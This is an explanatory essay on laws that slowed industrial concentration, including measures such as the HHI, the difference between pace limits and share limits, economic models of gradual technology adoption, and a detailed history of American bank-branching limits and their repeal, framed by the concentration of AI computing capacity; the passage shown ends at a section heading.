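# Laws that deliberately slowed industrial concentration, and what they suggest for AI

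## What it means for a law to slow concentration

Industrial concentration is the degree to which a few firms hold most of a market, or most of a scarce input such as farmland. In many industries it has risen for decades at a time, as larger firms undersold their rivals or bought them. Legislatures have sometimes tried to slow this process. American states restricted the opening of bank branches, and France, Britain and Japan required anyone planning a large store to get permission. These laws differed considerably in how they worked, whom they helped and how long they lasted. Their record is relevant to artificial intelligence (AI) because only a few companies own enough computing capacity to train the most capable models.

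### Measuring concentration

The simplest measure is the concentration ratio, the combined market share of the largest firms, usually the top four or five. However, it ignores how those firms divide their share. A market split 30, 30, 20 and 20 percent has the same four-firm ratio, 100 percent, as one split 85, 5, 5 and 5 percent, which is close to a monopoly.

The Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI) reflects this difference. It is the sum of the squares of each firm's percentage share. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Herfindahl-Hirschman Index* page calculates it for the first of these markets: 900 + 900 + 400 + 400 = 2,600. The lopsided market scores 7,300. The index runs from near 0, for a market of many tiny firms, to 10,000, for a monopoly, and American officials consider a market above 1,800 highly concentrated.

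Smith and Ocampo (2022), *The Evolution of U.S. Retail Concentration*, point out that the HHI is the chance that two dollars of spending picked at random went to the same firm, so an HHI of 2,600 means a 26 percent chance.

Every such figure depends on where the market's boundaries lie. Imagine a country of 100 equal towns, each with a single bank, whose residents all bank at home. Nationally each bank has 1 percent of the business, so the five-firm ratio is 5 percent and the HHI is 100, which is about as unconcentrated as a banking system gets. In every town, though, the HHI is 10,000. Smith and Ocampo give a formula that connects the two levels:

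national HHI = (chance that both dollars are in the same market × local HHI) + (chance that they are in different markets × chance that they still go to the same firm)

For the 100 towns, with the HHI on a scale from 0 to 1, that is (0.01 × 1) + (0.99 × 0) = 0.01, or 100 points. Now suppose five banks replace the hundred, each with a branch in every town and a fifth of the business in each. The national HHI rises from 100 to 2,000, while the local HHI falls from 10,000 to 2,000 because each resident can choose among five banks instead of one. A law confining every bank to its home town would have prevented this change. It would look successful by the national measure, but it would also have protected a hundred local monopolies.

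In much of the American economy, national concentration may have risen while local concentration fell. *Diverging Trends in National and Local Concentration* (Rossi-Hansberg, Sarte and Trachter, 2018) reports this pattern between 1990 and 2014. When an industry's top firm opened a plant, local concentration dropped and stayed lower for at least seven years. Retail is the disputed case. Smith and Ocampo found that between 1992 and 2012 the Herfindahl-Hirschman index for retail products rose both nationally, from 1.3 to 4.3 percent, and locally, from 6.4 to 8.6 percent. They traced part of the disagreement to weighting, since the earlier method gives more weight to markets that grew, and markets tend to become less concentrated as they grow. The rest came about equally from differences in data and in how narrowly each team defined a market. Their census data seem the better source for retail.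 Outside retail, they accept that local concentration has mostly been falling. A claim that a law "reduced concentration" therefore means little without knowing whether concentration was measured nationally or locally.

### Why markets consolidate, and what slowing means

Consolidation happens when fewer and larger firms come to hold a market. Much of it starts with economies of scale, meaning that cost per unit falls as a firm or plant grows. Suppose a mill costs $100,000 a year to run, plus a dollar for each sack of flour. At 10,000 sacks a year the cost is $11 a sack; at 100,000 sacks it is $2. The larger mill can charge $5 and make a profit, while the smaller one loses money at that price. The small miller can close, sell to a competitor or find customers who will pay more. Mergers speed up consolidation, and some owners merge for reasons that have little to do with cost, such as ending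 a price war.

Between 1992 and 2012, by Smith and Ocampo's count, the number of American retail firms fell from 593,000 to 523,000, while the number of shops fell by less than half as much. Fewer than 350 chains, each present in at least 50 local markets, raised their share of national sales from under 40 percent to 58 percent. Their average share within a local market hardly changed, but they operated in more markets, and this expansion accounts for 89 percent of the rise in national concentration. Smith and Ocampo list direct buying from foreign suppliers, bargaining power and investment in information technology as possible sources of the chains' cost advantage.

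A law can try to slow concentration, stop it or reverse it, and people often judge a law of one kind by the standard of another. Suppose the five largest firms hold 30 percent of a market and gain two points a year. A law that stops concentration keeps them at 30 percent, and one that reverses it brings them below 30. A law that slows it might cut the gain to one point a year. After ten years the firms would hold 40 percent instead of the 50 they would have held without the law, and they would take another ten years to reach 50. Opponents could still call the law a failure because the firms' share had grown since it took effect.

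### Share limits and pace limits

Laws that slow concentration work in two different ways. A share limit holds back the largest firms relative to the others, for example by forbidding any firm to own more than 40 percent of an industry's capacity. A pace limit slows expansion, or the use of some method, by firms of every size. A pace limit can lock in whoever is ahead, even though it sounds more neutral.

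In this example, three firms have 50, 30 and 20 units of capacity. With no rule, the two larger firms would grow by 10 percent a year and the smallest, which has the best product, by 30 percent. The table shows where they stand after five years with no rule, with a pace limit that caps every firm's growth at 10 percent a year, and with a share limit that makes the leader stop growing until its share falls below 40 percent.

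| | Leader's share | Second firm's share | Smallest firm's share | HHI | Total capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 50.0% | 30.0% | 20.0% | 3,800 | 100 |
| No rule | 39.6% | 23.8% | 36.6% | 3,475 | 203 |
| Pace limit | 50.0% | 30.0% | 20.0% | 3,800 | 161 |
| Share limit | 35.2% | 25.5% | 39.3% | 3,433 | 189 |

The pace limit does not slow the leader, which was going to grow by 10 percent anyway. It slows only the challenger, so the market ends up more concentrated than it would have been with no rule. A new entrant could not grow at all, because 10 percent of zero is zero. The share limit lets the challenger overtake the leader, although a year later the limit would start to constrain the challenger instead.

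If the pace limit let each firm add up to ten units a year instead of 10 percent, it would hold back only the smallest firm, and only from the third year. The shares after five years would be 42, 25 and 33 percent, much closer to the result with no rule. The example also assumes that the challenger is the firm trying to grow fastest. Where the leader is growing fastest, a pace limit does hold concentration down.

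### How these laws differ from antitrust

Antitrust law, the ordinary law against monopoly, also addresses concentration, but case by case. Under *Guideline 1* of the U.S. Department of Justice's 2023 merger guidelines, officials ask whether a merger would create or add to a highly concentrated market by enough to suggest that it may substantially lessen competition. ProMarket (2024) gives the example of a market with a Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI) of 1,800, in which a firm with 15 percent of the market merges with one that has 10 percent. The merger raises the index by 300 points to 2,100. The guidelines presume harm when the increase in a highly concentrated market is more than 100 points, so the companies would have to rebut that presumption. Antitrust law also forbids certain conduct, such as a dominant firm's deals to shut rivals out.

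A firm that grows by building more shops and charging less does not break competition law. Merger review can also miss a chain's expansion into new towns. If a chain buys the only grocer in a town where it had no store, the town's HHI, a measure of concentration, stays at its maximum of 10,000 and only the national figure rises. Laws that deliberately slow concentration apply to this sort of growth. They set a general rule in advance, which can restrict a firm that has done nothing a competition authority would object to.

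A rule counts as a case if it is public and binding, its stated aim is to protect smaller firms or delay a large-scale method, and its makers adopted it against market pressure. This excludes a company's own promise to go slowly, a court order that breaks up one monopolist, and a safety regulation that happens to be hard on small firms. Rules that voters pass by popular initiative and rules that agencies write under powers granted by statute both count, but each kind needs its own label because no legislature voted on the text. The criterion deliberately looks only at the stated aim, which may differ from the real one. Lawmakers may say they are protecting small shops when they are mostly protecting a well-organized trade association, and the best way to find out is to look at who gained.

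### Five tests for every case

The same questions apply to each law: whether it constrained anyone, whether it changed concentration, what it cost and who paid, and how long it lasted.

A rule binds if it makes firms do something they would otherwise not have done. A 40 percent ceiling on market share changes nothing in an industry where no firm has more than 15 percent. Firms may still find ways to avoid a strict rule. Substitution occurs when a regulated firm switches to a form of business that the rule does not cover, as when a limit on stores above a certain floor area leads a chain to build many stores just below it. Leakage occurs when the activity moves to a place where the rule does not apply, such as the next county. Grandfathering exempts whatever existed before the rule took effect, which weakens the law from the start and gives firms a reason to build quickly while the bill is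 being debated.

The hardest question is whether the law changed concentration, because nobody can observe what would have happened without it. Comparing the market before and after is not enough, as Smith and Ocampo's figures for American retail show. The national HHI rose by 1 percentage point in the 15 years up to 1997 and by 2.3 points in the next ten, and then leveled off. In a before-and-after comparison, a moderately effective law that began in 1997 could have seemed to speed up consolidation, and a law that began in 2007 and had no effect would have seemed to slow it.

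Economists usually deal with this by difference-in-differences, which compares the change over time in places a law affected with the change in places it did not:

effect = (after − before, where the law applied) − (after − before, where it did not)

*Difference-in-Differences Designs* (Baker, Callaway and colleagues, 2025), a guide to the method, uses the expansion of Medicaid, American public health insurance for people on low incomes, as an example. Between 2013 and 2014, deaths per 100,000 adults rose by 3.7 in states that expanded the program and by 6.3 in states that did not, so the estimated effect is a reduction of 2.6. Without the comparison, the expansion would seem to have done harm. That estimate counts every adult equally. Counting every county equally instead gives an increase of 0.1, or almost no effect. The same choice arises with concentration, where averaging over towns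 can give a different estimate of a law's effect than averaging over customers.

The method assumes that without the law, both groups of places would have changed by the same amount, which economists call parallel trends. Nobody can test this directly, and it is doubtful whenever legislatures choose the law for reasons connected with the outcome. A state is surely more likely to tax chain stores when its independent shops are closing unusually fast. Baker and colleagues list two further conditions that matter a great deal for laws of this kind. The law must have no effect before it starts, which a rush to build would violate. It must also have no effect on the comparison places, which leakage would violate. If a chain shut out of one state opens its stores across the border, concentration rises there because of the law, and the comparison exaggerates how much the law achieved. A law that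 covers a whole country leaves no untouched region to compare with, so researchers have to use foreign countries or differences in how strictly local officials applied the law.

American states often adopted the same law in different years, and the standard regression in older studies partly compared later adopters with states that already had the law. In theory this can turn a positive effect into a negative estimate. Hull (2026), *How Different are Different Differences-in-Differences?*, recalculated 1,430 estimates from 116 papers with two newer methods. The sign changed in 15 percent of comparisons with one method and 12 percent with the other, and most of those changes were within the range of statistical noise. Hull calculates that the older regression yields a statistically significant result of the wrong sign at most about 2 percent of the time. So the older literature on state laws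 can be trusted fairly well on this point, with more caution where many states had the law before the data begin, since reversals were more common there. The paper does not address whether the states would have followed parallel trends without the law.

The cost of a law that slows concentration is mostly the savings that larger firms would have passed on to customers, and it is easy to overestimate or underestimate. Using a standard model of competition among a few sellers, Smith and Ocampo estimate that rising local concentration added about 1.6 percentage points to retailers' margins over 20 years. Retail prices fell by 34 percent relative to other prices in the same period. Chains did not cause all of that fall, but a law that kept them out might well have left shoppers paying more overall, even though it would have spared them the higher margins.

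Who paid for a law is a separate question from how much it cost. If a town has two supermarkets and a rule against a third, prices stay higher than competition would allow, and economists call the extra income a rent. Shoppers pay it and the owners of the two supermarkets collect it, even if the council passed the rule to help the corner shop. Grandfathering tends to produce such rents because it gives incumbents (the firms already in the market) something that newcomers cannot get.

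Any measure of how long a law lasted has to include how long it constrained firms, since some rules stay on the books for years after firms have found a way around them. What happened after repeal also matters. If concentration then jumped to the level it would have reached without the law, the law had only delayed consolidation. If concentration stayed lower, the delay had changed the industry permanently.

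## The argument for slowing concentration by law, and the argument against

The case for a law that slows concentration has four steps. First, a firm that stops growing loses ground to its rivals, so no firm can safely slow down alone. Second, fast consolidation harms people outside the firms: workers and towns lose their livelihoods, a few owners gain political power, the economy may become more fragile, and rivals that are hard to rebuild disappear. Third, a law can make every firm slow down at once. Fourth, the benefits of slowing exceed the value of the output the public gives up. Each step faces a serious objection, and the case fails if any step does.

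### No firm can slow down alone

The flour millers in the previous section are under pressure to grow because a miller who expands will undersell one who stays small. Even if both would rather stay small, neither can count on the other to do so.

*The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) models a similar problem in automation. When a firm replaces workers, those workers have less to spend, and the whole industry loses sales. If automating one task causes a loss of ℓ and N equal firms share the market, the automating firm bears only ℓ/N and its rivals bear the rest, so each firm automates more than the firms would if they decided together. A tax of ℓ(1 − 1/N) per task corrects this. With ten firms and a loss of $100, the automating firm bears $10 of the loss and pays a $90 tax.

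This formula poses a problem for anyone who also wants many firms. A monopolist bears the entire $100, so the right tax is zero, but with 100 firms the right tax is $99. In this model concentration weakens the race, so a law that kept more rivals in business could intensify it.

A more basic objection is that customers gain when they switch to a cheaper rival, so the original firm's loss is not in itself a loss to society. The pressure to grow also weakens as economies of scale run out. Growing from 10,000 sacks to 100,000 saves the miller $9 a sack, but growing tenfold again saves only another 90 cents. The race is therefore a stronger reason for a law in industries where costs keep falling over a very wide range of sizes.

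### Costs that fall on other people

The best-measured harm is to displaced workers. *Optimal Gradualism* (Lehr and Restrepo, 2024) uses two earlier estimates for the United States. Between 1992 and 2007, workers in industries exposed to Chinese imports lost income worth half a year's earnings compared with unexposed workers. The wages of people who held routine jobs in 1985 fell 16 percent by 2007 relative to those of similar workers in other occupations.

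However, these losses came from trade and automation, and many small firms installing the same machines would have displaced the same workers. The government could also let change go ahead and compensate the people it hurts, but in practice it compensates them poorly. Lehr and Restrepo cite an estimate that for each dollar workers lost to import competition, payments from the American program meant to help them rose by less than one cent.

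Fragility can be an argument for or against slowing concentration. Five national banks that make the same bad loans may fail together, but a bank confined to one town may fail when the town's main employer closes. The loss of rivals matters most where entry is expensive. If two grocers close and the survivor raises its prices, someone can open another shop. A new steelmaker has to pay for a whole plant before it can sell anything, and the incumbent can cut prices as soon as that plant opens.

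### The democratic case

Some supporters of these laws care less about such costs than about self-government. In *Other People's Money*, a series of articles for *Harper's Weekly* in 1913 and 1914, the lawyer Louis Brandeis attacked the "Money Trust", a small group of bankers who controlled much of the country's credit and sat on the boards of its largest companies. J. P. Morgan & Co. had told a congressional committee that great transactions required large banks. Brandeis replied that "Bigness has been an important factor in the rise of the Money Trust", citing big railroads and industrial trusts and the big banks that served as their instruments. A later article began, "We must break the Money Trust or the Money Trust will break us." Brandeis also doubted that such men could run the companies they controlled, and pointed to the New Haven Railroad, which had a series of disastrous wrecks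 under its celebrated directors. He returned to the subject as a Supreme Court justice in his 1933 dissent in Liggett v. Lee.

Senator Estes Kefauver of Tennessee made a similar argument for the Celler-Kefauver Act, the 1950 merger law. He told the Senate that mergers were moving control of business from local communities to a few large cities. He warned that people who lost the power to direct their economic welfare would also lose the means to direct their political future. *The Fruits of Price Investigation*, his later article on hearings into prices, includes the view that economic power on a large scale belongs "only in a government of the people". Merger law works case by case, unlike the general limits discussed here, but its aim was similar. A U.S. Senate (1950) report described the bill's purpose as limiting future increases in concentration, so the aim was to slow the process, not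 reverse it. The Institute for Local Self-Reliance (2022), which campaigns against corporate concentration, emphasizes the lawmakers' concern that communities keep enough control of local business to run their own affairs.

Evidence about prices cannot refute this argument, since its supporters may accept higher prices in return for local control. They still have to say how much more they would pay. Local ownership also does not always spread power. The only banker in a small town can decide who gets a mortgage there, and may have more influence over its residents than any distant chain.

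### Whether a law can bind every firm, and whom it serves

Companies got around the first American merger law for 36 years. The Clayton Act of 1914 prohibited a company from destroying competition by buying its competitors' stock, so companies bought the competitors' factories and other assets instead. When President Truman signed the 1950 act that closed this gap, he blamed the gap for much of the concentration since 1914, according to the signing statement published by the Truman Library (1950). *Celler-Kefauver Act Amends Antitrust Legislation* (Bean, 2023) recounts that companies then adapted to the new law by turning to conglomerate mergers, which join firms in unrelated industries.

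The more damaging objection is that a legislature with the power to bind every firm can use it to favor some of them. The economist George Stigler argued in "The Theory of Economic Regulation" (1971) that industries generally obtain regulation for themselves and that officials design and run it "primarily for its benefit". Carrigan and Coglianese explain in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that Stigler was attacking the idea that regulation exists only to correct market failures. In Stigler's account, an industry can use the state to control who may enter its market.

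ProMarket (2021) explains that his reasoning rests on how people organize. Suppose a rule against new supermarkets costs ten million shoppers $3 a year each, or $30 million in total. The 500 existing stores collect $20 million of it, or $40,000 each, and the other $10 million is waste. No shopper will study the bill or travel to the capital to save $3, but a store owner may well spend several thousand dollars on lobbying to keep $40,000. The rule passes even though shoppers lose more than the stores gain.

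Sam Peltzman, in *Toward a More General Theory of Regulation* (1976), turned this into a formal model and qualified it. Using the political process takes money and effort, which limits both the size of the winning group and how much it gains. Each further price increase angers more voters, so a politician will usually give the protected firms less than they could extract. If Peltzman is right, the typical protective law keeps prices above the competitive level but below what a monopolist would charge.

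Critics writing for ProMarket object that Stigler overclaimed by presenting capture as the norm. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) summarizes Peltzman's later, less absolute view. Even rules that do some good and apply equally to everyone can favor large firms and speed up consolidation, because large firms spread the cost of compliance over more sales. Peltzman's examples include the American banking reforms of 2010, which led many smaller banks to leave the market.

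Stigler's theory is harder to apply when a law protects small firms from large ones. A national chain is one well-funded organization, while independent grocers are numerous and scattered, so by Stigler's logic the chain should have the advantage. But the grocers have trade associations and live in every legislative district, and a chain may threaten a grocer's entire livelihood. Economists later tested which interests prevailed by studying the campaigns to repeal American limits on bank branches. The theory is a strong reason to ask who lobbied for a law, but a law can serve a lobby and still slow concentration.

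### What the public gives up

Brandeis thought that restraining large companies would reduce output only slightly. In his 1912 essay *Trusts and Efficiency*, he argued that a business could be "too large to be efficient as well as too small", and that no prominent American trust had been formed out of a desire for efficiency. An obvious objection is that smaller companies would undersell inefficient giants, making a law unnecessary. Brandeis answered that the trusts had combined to escape competition, often to preserve inefficient businesses.

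That may be a fair account of companies that grew by buying their rivals, but it fits modern retail chains much less well. The chains that Smith and Ocampo studied grew mainly by entering more local markets, while retail prices were falling relative to other prices. *Turning Back the Clock*, published by the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market advocacy group, makes the same complaint about merger law in the decades after 1950. It argues that courts harmed consumers by "condemning bigness for its own sake", even when the mergers were not especially large. Whether the benefits of a law exceed the lost output therefore depends on how the industry's leaders became large.

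### Models in which gradual change is better

Several recent economic models support a weaker claim, that an economy can gain from adopting a new technology slowly.

In Lehr and Restrepo's model, machines or imports push down wages in certain jobs, and workers are slow to leave those jobs. They estimate that only 2.7 percent of workers a year moved out of disrupted routine work. At that rate, about half would still be there after 25 years, not counting retirement. The best policy in their calculations is a tax on automation of 7.5 to 10 percent between 1985 and 1995, falling to 1 percent by 2020 in the scenario with the quickest phase-out. They also studied Colombia, which cut its tariffs steeply over two years from 1990. In their model, the best policy would have kept tariffs at a quarter of their original level after ten years.

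Two things would overturn this result. If the government could send money directly to the displaced workers, the best tax would be zero. If workers changed jobs quickly, there would be little to gain by waiting. Colombia's rapid reform would have been right only if 20 percent of affected workers had changed jobs each year, but an estimated 3 percent did.

But Lehr and Restrepo find no gain from slower technological progress itself. A small tax deters only the uses of a machine that were barely worthwhile, so the country loses almost no output, and the government can hand back the revenue. Slower progress makes every machine in use less productive than it would have been and raises no revenue. By this reasoning, a temporary tax is a better way to slow an industry than a rule that keeps better methods from being developed.

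In *Inefficient Automation* (2024), Beraja and Zorzi add the assumption that displaced workers cannot borrow. A worker who will earn a decent wage in five years may be unable to pay the rent now. Firms ignore this when they decide how fast to automate, so they automate too fast even by the standard of a government that does not care about inequality. The best tax on automation starts at about 5 percent, rises to nearly 7 percent over a decade and reaches zero around year 25. With the tax, automation takes 22 years to get halfway instead of 16.

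The average gain from the tax is small, at 0.20 percent of consumption. Workers in automated occupations gain 0.80 percent, while other workers lose 0.19 percent and later generations lose 0.08 percent. In their 2022 draft, Beraja and Zorzi estimated the average gain at 4 percent, twenty times as much, so the size of the benefit is far less certain than the case for some delay. Transfers generous enough to let displaced workers maintain their spending would remove the need for the tax. Beraja and Zorzi calculate that matching the tax's benefit to those workers would cost about $19,000 each, or $1.1 trillion in total.

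In Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, the reason for delay is danger. A new technology may turn out to have disastrous uses, and some sectors that have adopted it will be unable to switch back. A sector should adopt it when:

extra output now > μ × λ × η × (loss from being stuck with it after a disaster)

μ is the current probability that the technology is disastrous, λ is the yearly rate at which a disaster would occur if it is, and η is the chance that the sector cannot switch back. In the example, these start at 20, 5 and 50 percent. By the formula, μ falls with each year that passes without a disaster, to about 8 percent after 20 years and 3 percent after 40. Sectors with the least potential for harm adopt first. Full adoption takes about 40 years if the technology grows by 2.6 percent a year and almost 60 if it grows by 3.8 percent. Faster growth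 calls for more delay because the potential damage grows with the technology's power.

If every sector could switch back to the old technology, η would be zero and each should adopt the new one as soon as it was better. Acemoglu and Lensman also note that faster adoption could be best if regulation prevented misuse. Their most debatable assumption is that society learns as much by waiting as by using the technology. If people discover the dangers mainly through use, some early adoption is worthwhile as an experiment.

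Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, allow for learning in both ways. They consider a regulator who does not know what a firm has learned privately, or how far it ignores harm to others. The policy with the best guaranteed outcome in the worst case is a cap on how far the technology can scale in each period, which the regulator revises as evidence arrives. Scaling more slowly than the cap allows does no harm, because the firm is waiting for information that would also protect the public. The result depends on the firm being too willing to take risks, because a cap cannot speed up a firm that is too timid.

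These models concern how fast an economy adopts a technology, and the firms in them do not differ in size or compete for market share. They can justify a pace limit but not a share limit, and a pace limit can leave the leading firm further ahead. Anyone who uses them to defend a law protecting small firms has to show that the larger firms were the ones spreading the disruptive method, and that holding them back slowed its spread. The taxes recommended in the two models of displaced workers also fade away within a few decades, so those models are a poor defense of a permanent limit.

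## Limits on where a firm may operate: American bank branches

For most of the twentieth century, American law restricted where a bank could open an office. In 1975 only 14 states let a bank open branches anywhere within their borders, 12 banned branches altogether, and no state let a banking company from another state buy one of its banks. By 1997 almost all of these limits were gone. The states repealed them in different years, so economists could compare places with and without them, which is rarely possible for laws of this kind.

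Limits on territory resemble both pace limits and share limits. They applied to every bank, as a pace limit does, but constrained only the banks that could have done well outside their home towns. A bank confined to one town could not grow much beyond what the town could support, so the national effect was close to that of a share limit.

### One charter, one place

A bank needs a charter, a government's permission to operate. In the early United States, state legislatures granted charters, often for one town or county. *Regulation and Deregulation of the US Banking Industry* (Kroszner and Strahan, 2014) traces this practice partly to the states' need for money. The Constitution prevented states from issuing paper money or taxing interstate commerce, so they raised revenue from banks through charter fees, taxes and part-ownership. In the early nineteenth century, banks supplied more than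 a tenth of state revenue in a dozen states, and more than half in Massachusetts and Delaware. A bank from another state paid no charter fee, which gave the legislature a reason to keep it out. A charter for the only bank in a county was worth more than a charter for one of five, and the legislature could collect part of the difference.

The limits on branches also had more respectable purposes. Banks at that time issued their own paper notes, which holders could exchange for coin at the bank's office. A dishonest banker could put the office somewhere so remote that few people would make the trip, and limits on location made this harder. Lawmakers also feared that banks free to expand would gain too much financial power. *The Benefits of Branching Deregulation* (Jayaratne and Strahan, 1997) quotes the secretary of the Independent Bankers Association, who warned Congress in 1939 that branch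 banking would create a system "monopolistic, undemocratic and with tinges of fascism". This is close to Brandeis's argument against the Money Trust, though the association's members also stood to lose business to the branches.

The strictest rule, unit banking, limited a bank to one office. Many states allowed branches but restricted them. Until 1982, a Pennsylvania bank could open branches only in the county of its head office and the counties next to it. Until the early 1990s, Illinois could forbid a bank to open a branch within a certain number of feet of another bank's main office.

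Two federal laws kept banks from avoiding the state rules. Since the Civil War, banks had been able to take a federal charter instead of a state one. The McFadden Act of 1927 let federally chartered banks open branches only in the city of their headquarters, and only if their state allowed branches. Jayaratne and Strahan cite research showing that states with many small, weakly capitalized banks tended to favor the act, as Stigler's theory of regulation would predict.

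The other law dealt with holding companies, which own several separately chartered banks. The Douglas Amendment to the Bank Holding Company Act of 1956 barred a holding company from buying a bank outside its home state unless the other state's law permitted the purchase. Congress thus let each state decide, and for the next 22 years every state kept outside holding companies out.

### Ways around the limits

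Banks looked for ways around these rules long before 1956. After the Civil War, railroads and large manufacturers grew to need more than a one-office bank could provide. From the 1890s, investors responded by forming chain banks, in which the same people held the controlling shares of several banks. Each bank had one charter and one location, as the law required, but the owners could run them together. A few years later, holding companies began doing the same through a single corporation. They spread across state lines after the McFadden Act and grew quickly after the Second World War until the Douglas Amendment stopped them.

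The 1956 law seems to have worked, at least for a while. The economic historians Fohlin and Jaremski write in the magazine Financial History (2023) that banks returned to ordinary branching wherever their states allowed it. Branches outside a bank's headquarters city increased from about 2,500 to 5,300 during the 1950s.

Banks later got around the limits by exploiting the legal definitions of a bank and a branch. A loan production office arranges loans but takes no deposits, so a bank could open one in a state where it could not open a branch. A "nonbank bank" either took deposits that customers could withdraw on demand or made commercial loans, but not both, and so fell outside the legal definition of a bank. Banks could also issue credit cards in other states without opening offices there. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled that a bank could charge customers anywhere in the country the interest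 rate that its home state allowed. Delaware and South Dakota then abolished their interest ceilings, and card companies moved there.

Lending therefore crossed state lines well before the law changed, but deposit-taking mostly did not. Jayaratne and Strahan cite figures showing that companies from other states held 2 percent of deposits in the typical state in 1979 and 28 percent by 1994, after the states had opened their borders. So the rules on deposits still constrained banks in the late 1970s, despite decades of attempts to avoid them. But once a New York bank could lend in Ohio, it became hard to justify barring it from taking deposits there.

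### Repeal, state by state

In 1978 Maine became the first state to agree to let out-of-state holding companies buy its banks, provided their home states gave Maine's companies the same right. No state took up the offer until 1982, when Alaska, Massachusetts and New York began admitting out-of-state companies. By the end of 1992, every state except Hawaii let out-of-state companies buy its banks.

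Over roughly the same period, states relaxed the limits on branches within their own borders. They usually first let holding companies buy banks around the state and turn them into branches of a single bank, then let banks open new branches. Between 1970 and 1994, 38 states removed restrictions on branching, some under pressure from the Comptroller of the Currency, the federal official who supervises nationally chartered banks. In the mid-1980s the Comptroller used a clause in an 1864 law to let these banks branch freely in states where savings institutions already could. By then cash machines had also made local protection less valuable to small banks, so they had less reason to defend it.

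The Riegle-Neal Act of 1994 removed the remaining limits on where banks could operate. According to Amel's *Trends in the Structure of Federally Insured Depository Institutions, 1984–94*, holding companies could buy banks anywhere in the country from September 1995, and banks could run branches across state lines by June 1997. But the act also capped the share of deposits that a bank could reach through purchases.

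### Concentration before and after

Fohlin and Jaremski measure concentration by the share of all bank assets held by the five largest banks. According to figures in Financial History, this share was 10 percent in 1928, 17.8 percent in 1940 and 17.2 percent in 1993. The five largest banks thus held about the same share in 1993 as in 1940, while large firms took over much of American retailing. By 2008, 14 years after Riegle-Neal, their share had reached 48.7 percent.

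The 2008 figures somewhat exaggerate the change, because in a crisis the largest banks attract depositors and take over failing banks. But much of the rise came earlier. *Banking industry consolidation and market structure* (Wheelock, 2011) reports that the ten largest banks held 15 percent of deposits in both 1984 and 1993, and 28 percent by 1999.

The states' reforms in the 1980s appear to have had quite different effects from the federal one. *Mergers and acquisitions in banking and other financial services* (Meyer 1998), the congressional testimony of a Federal Reserve governor, includes a table of banking organizations' shares of domestic bank assets. Between 1980 and 1990 the share of the five largest went from 13.5 to 13.1 percent, while that of the 100 largest rose from 51.4 to 65.4 percent. All of that gain went to organizations ranked sixth to hundredth, many of them regional companies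 that grew by buying banks in their own and nearby states. The five-bank share alone would suggest that the state reforms had no effect.

Kroszner and Strahan used a difference-in-differences comparison of the states from 1976 to 1994 to separate the effect of the reforms from other trends, such as better computers. After a state allowed statewide branching, the share of its bank assets held by banks with less than $100 million fell by 3.1 percentage points. It fell by about 1.2 points more after the state admitted outside companies, though that estimate could be due to chance. Together the two reforms account for about half of the decline in small banks' share over the period. The rest had other causes, so small banks would have lost ground even if the limits had stayed.

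The number of banks shows the same delay. The country had about 25,500 banks in 1929. Failures and mergers cut this to about 15,000 by the end of the 1930s, and it then barely changed for nearly half a century. After 1980 it fell steeply, mostly through mergers. Commercial banks and savings institutions together numbered about 19,000 in 1980 and 7,000 in 2010. The FDIC (2026), the federal agency that insures deposits, counted 4,238 in the second quarter of 2026, which is 78 percent fewer than in 1980.

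The number of commercial bank offices rose from 57,227 in 1984 to 90,117 in 2008, according to a Cato Institute article. It has fallen since then, but far more slowly than the number of banks.

Concentration within local markets barely changed. Kroszner and Strahan calculated an average deposit-based Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI) of 1,909 for metropolitan areas. They estimated that statewide branching lowered it by 19 points and interstate banking by 79, but neither estimate is statistically distinguishable from zero. Wheelock also found little change in the average local market. Adams (2012) found no significant increase between 2000 and 2010, when there were more than 150 bank mergers a year.

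In the imaginary country of 100 one-bank towns, letting banks expand cut the local HHI from 10,000 to 2,000. Nothing so dramatic happened in practice, partly because of two features of American law. Outside the unit-banking states, the limits had mostly stopped a bank from leaving its area, but had not stopped it from buying local competitors. And when a state admitted outsiders, it usually let them buy existing banks first and open new branches later. If an outsider buys one of a town's three banks, the town still has three.

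Kroszner and Strahan's average covers only metropolitan areas, so it leaves out the places where a local monopoly was most likely, such as farm towns. Even so, the evidence gives little support to the fear that national consolidation would leave most customers with fewer banks to choose from. The limits did slow national concentration, probably by decades. There is no sign that they changed where the industry was heading, since the largest banks' share nearly tripled within 15 years once they were free to expand.

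### What customers paid

Jayaratne and Strahan set out to measure what the limits cost in worse banking. They added up the accounts of all the banks in each state for each year from 1978 to 1992 and estimated this equation:

y(state, year) = national effect of the year + fixed effect of the state + γ₁ × branching + γ₂ × interstate + error

Here y is a measure of performance, such as loan losses. "Branching" equals 1 if the state allowed statewide branches that year and 0 if it did not, and "interstate" is defined the same way for whether the state allowed outside holding companies. The year effects control for booms and recessions that hit the whole country, and the state effects control for lasting differences between states. The coefficients γ₁ and γ₂ give the average change in y after each reform, net of those effects. The sample excludes the year in which a state changed its law, as well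 as Delaware and South Dakota because of their credit card business.

They then used the equation to calculate what the average state would have looked like over the period under each set of rules.

| | No statewide branching or interstate banking | Statewide branching only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loan losses, share of loans | 1.2% | 0.6% | 0.4% |
| Operating costs, share of assets | 3.5% | 3.3% | 3.3% |
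| Average interest rate on loans | 11.5% | 11.1% | 10.8% |

Statewide branching would have halved loan losses and cut the interest rate by 0.4 percentage points, or $400 a year on a loan of $100,000. Banks' profits rose slightly at most, so most of the savings went to borrowers. The gains in the last column are much less certain, because most states admitted outside companies at around the same time and the gains lost statistical significance when Jayaratne and Strahan controlled for each state's business cycle.

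Jayaratne and Strahan considered three explanations for why a bank with branches would lose less money on loans. One was economies of scale, which was unlikely because there was little evidence that costs kept falling once a bank had more than about $500 million in assets, and large banks improved more than small ones. Another was that managers may have worked harder once someone could buy their bank and dismiss them, but this was difficult to measure.

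The best-supported explanation is that well-run banks took business from badly run ones. The evidence is the six-year change in market share of each state's most profitable banks, chosen so that together they held about half of the state's bank assets. Their share rose from 49.9 to 51.7 percent before the reform and from 51.3 to 59.8 percent after it. The old rules had protected badly managed banks by keeping better ones in neighboring counties from opening offices nearby. This hurt the badly managed banks' borrowers and benefited their owners and managers. Measures of concentration would have missed the problem, because the number of banks in a town does not show whether any of them is well run.

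### Did branching make states grow faster?

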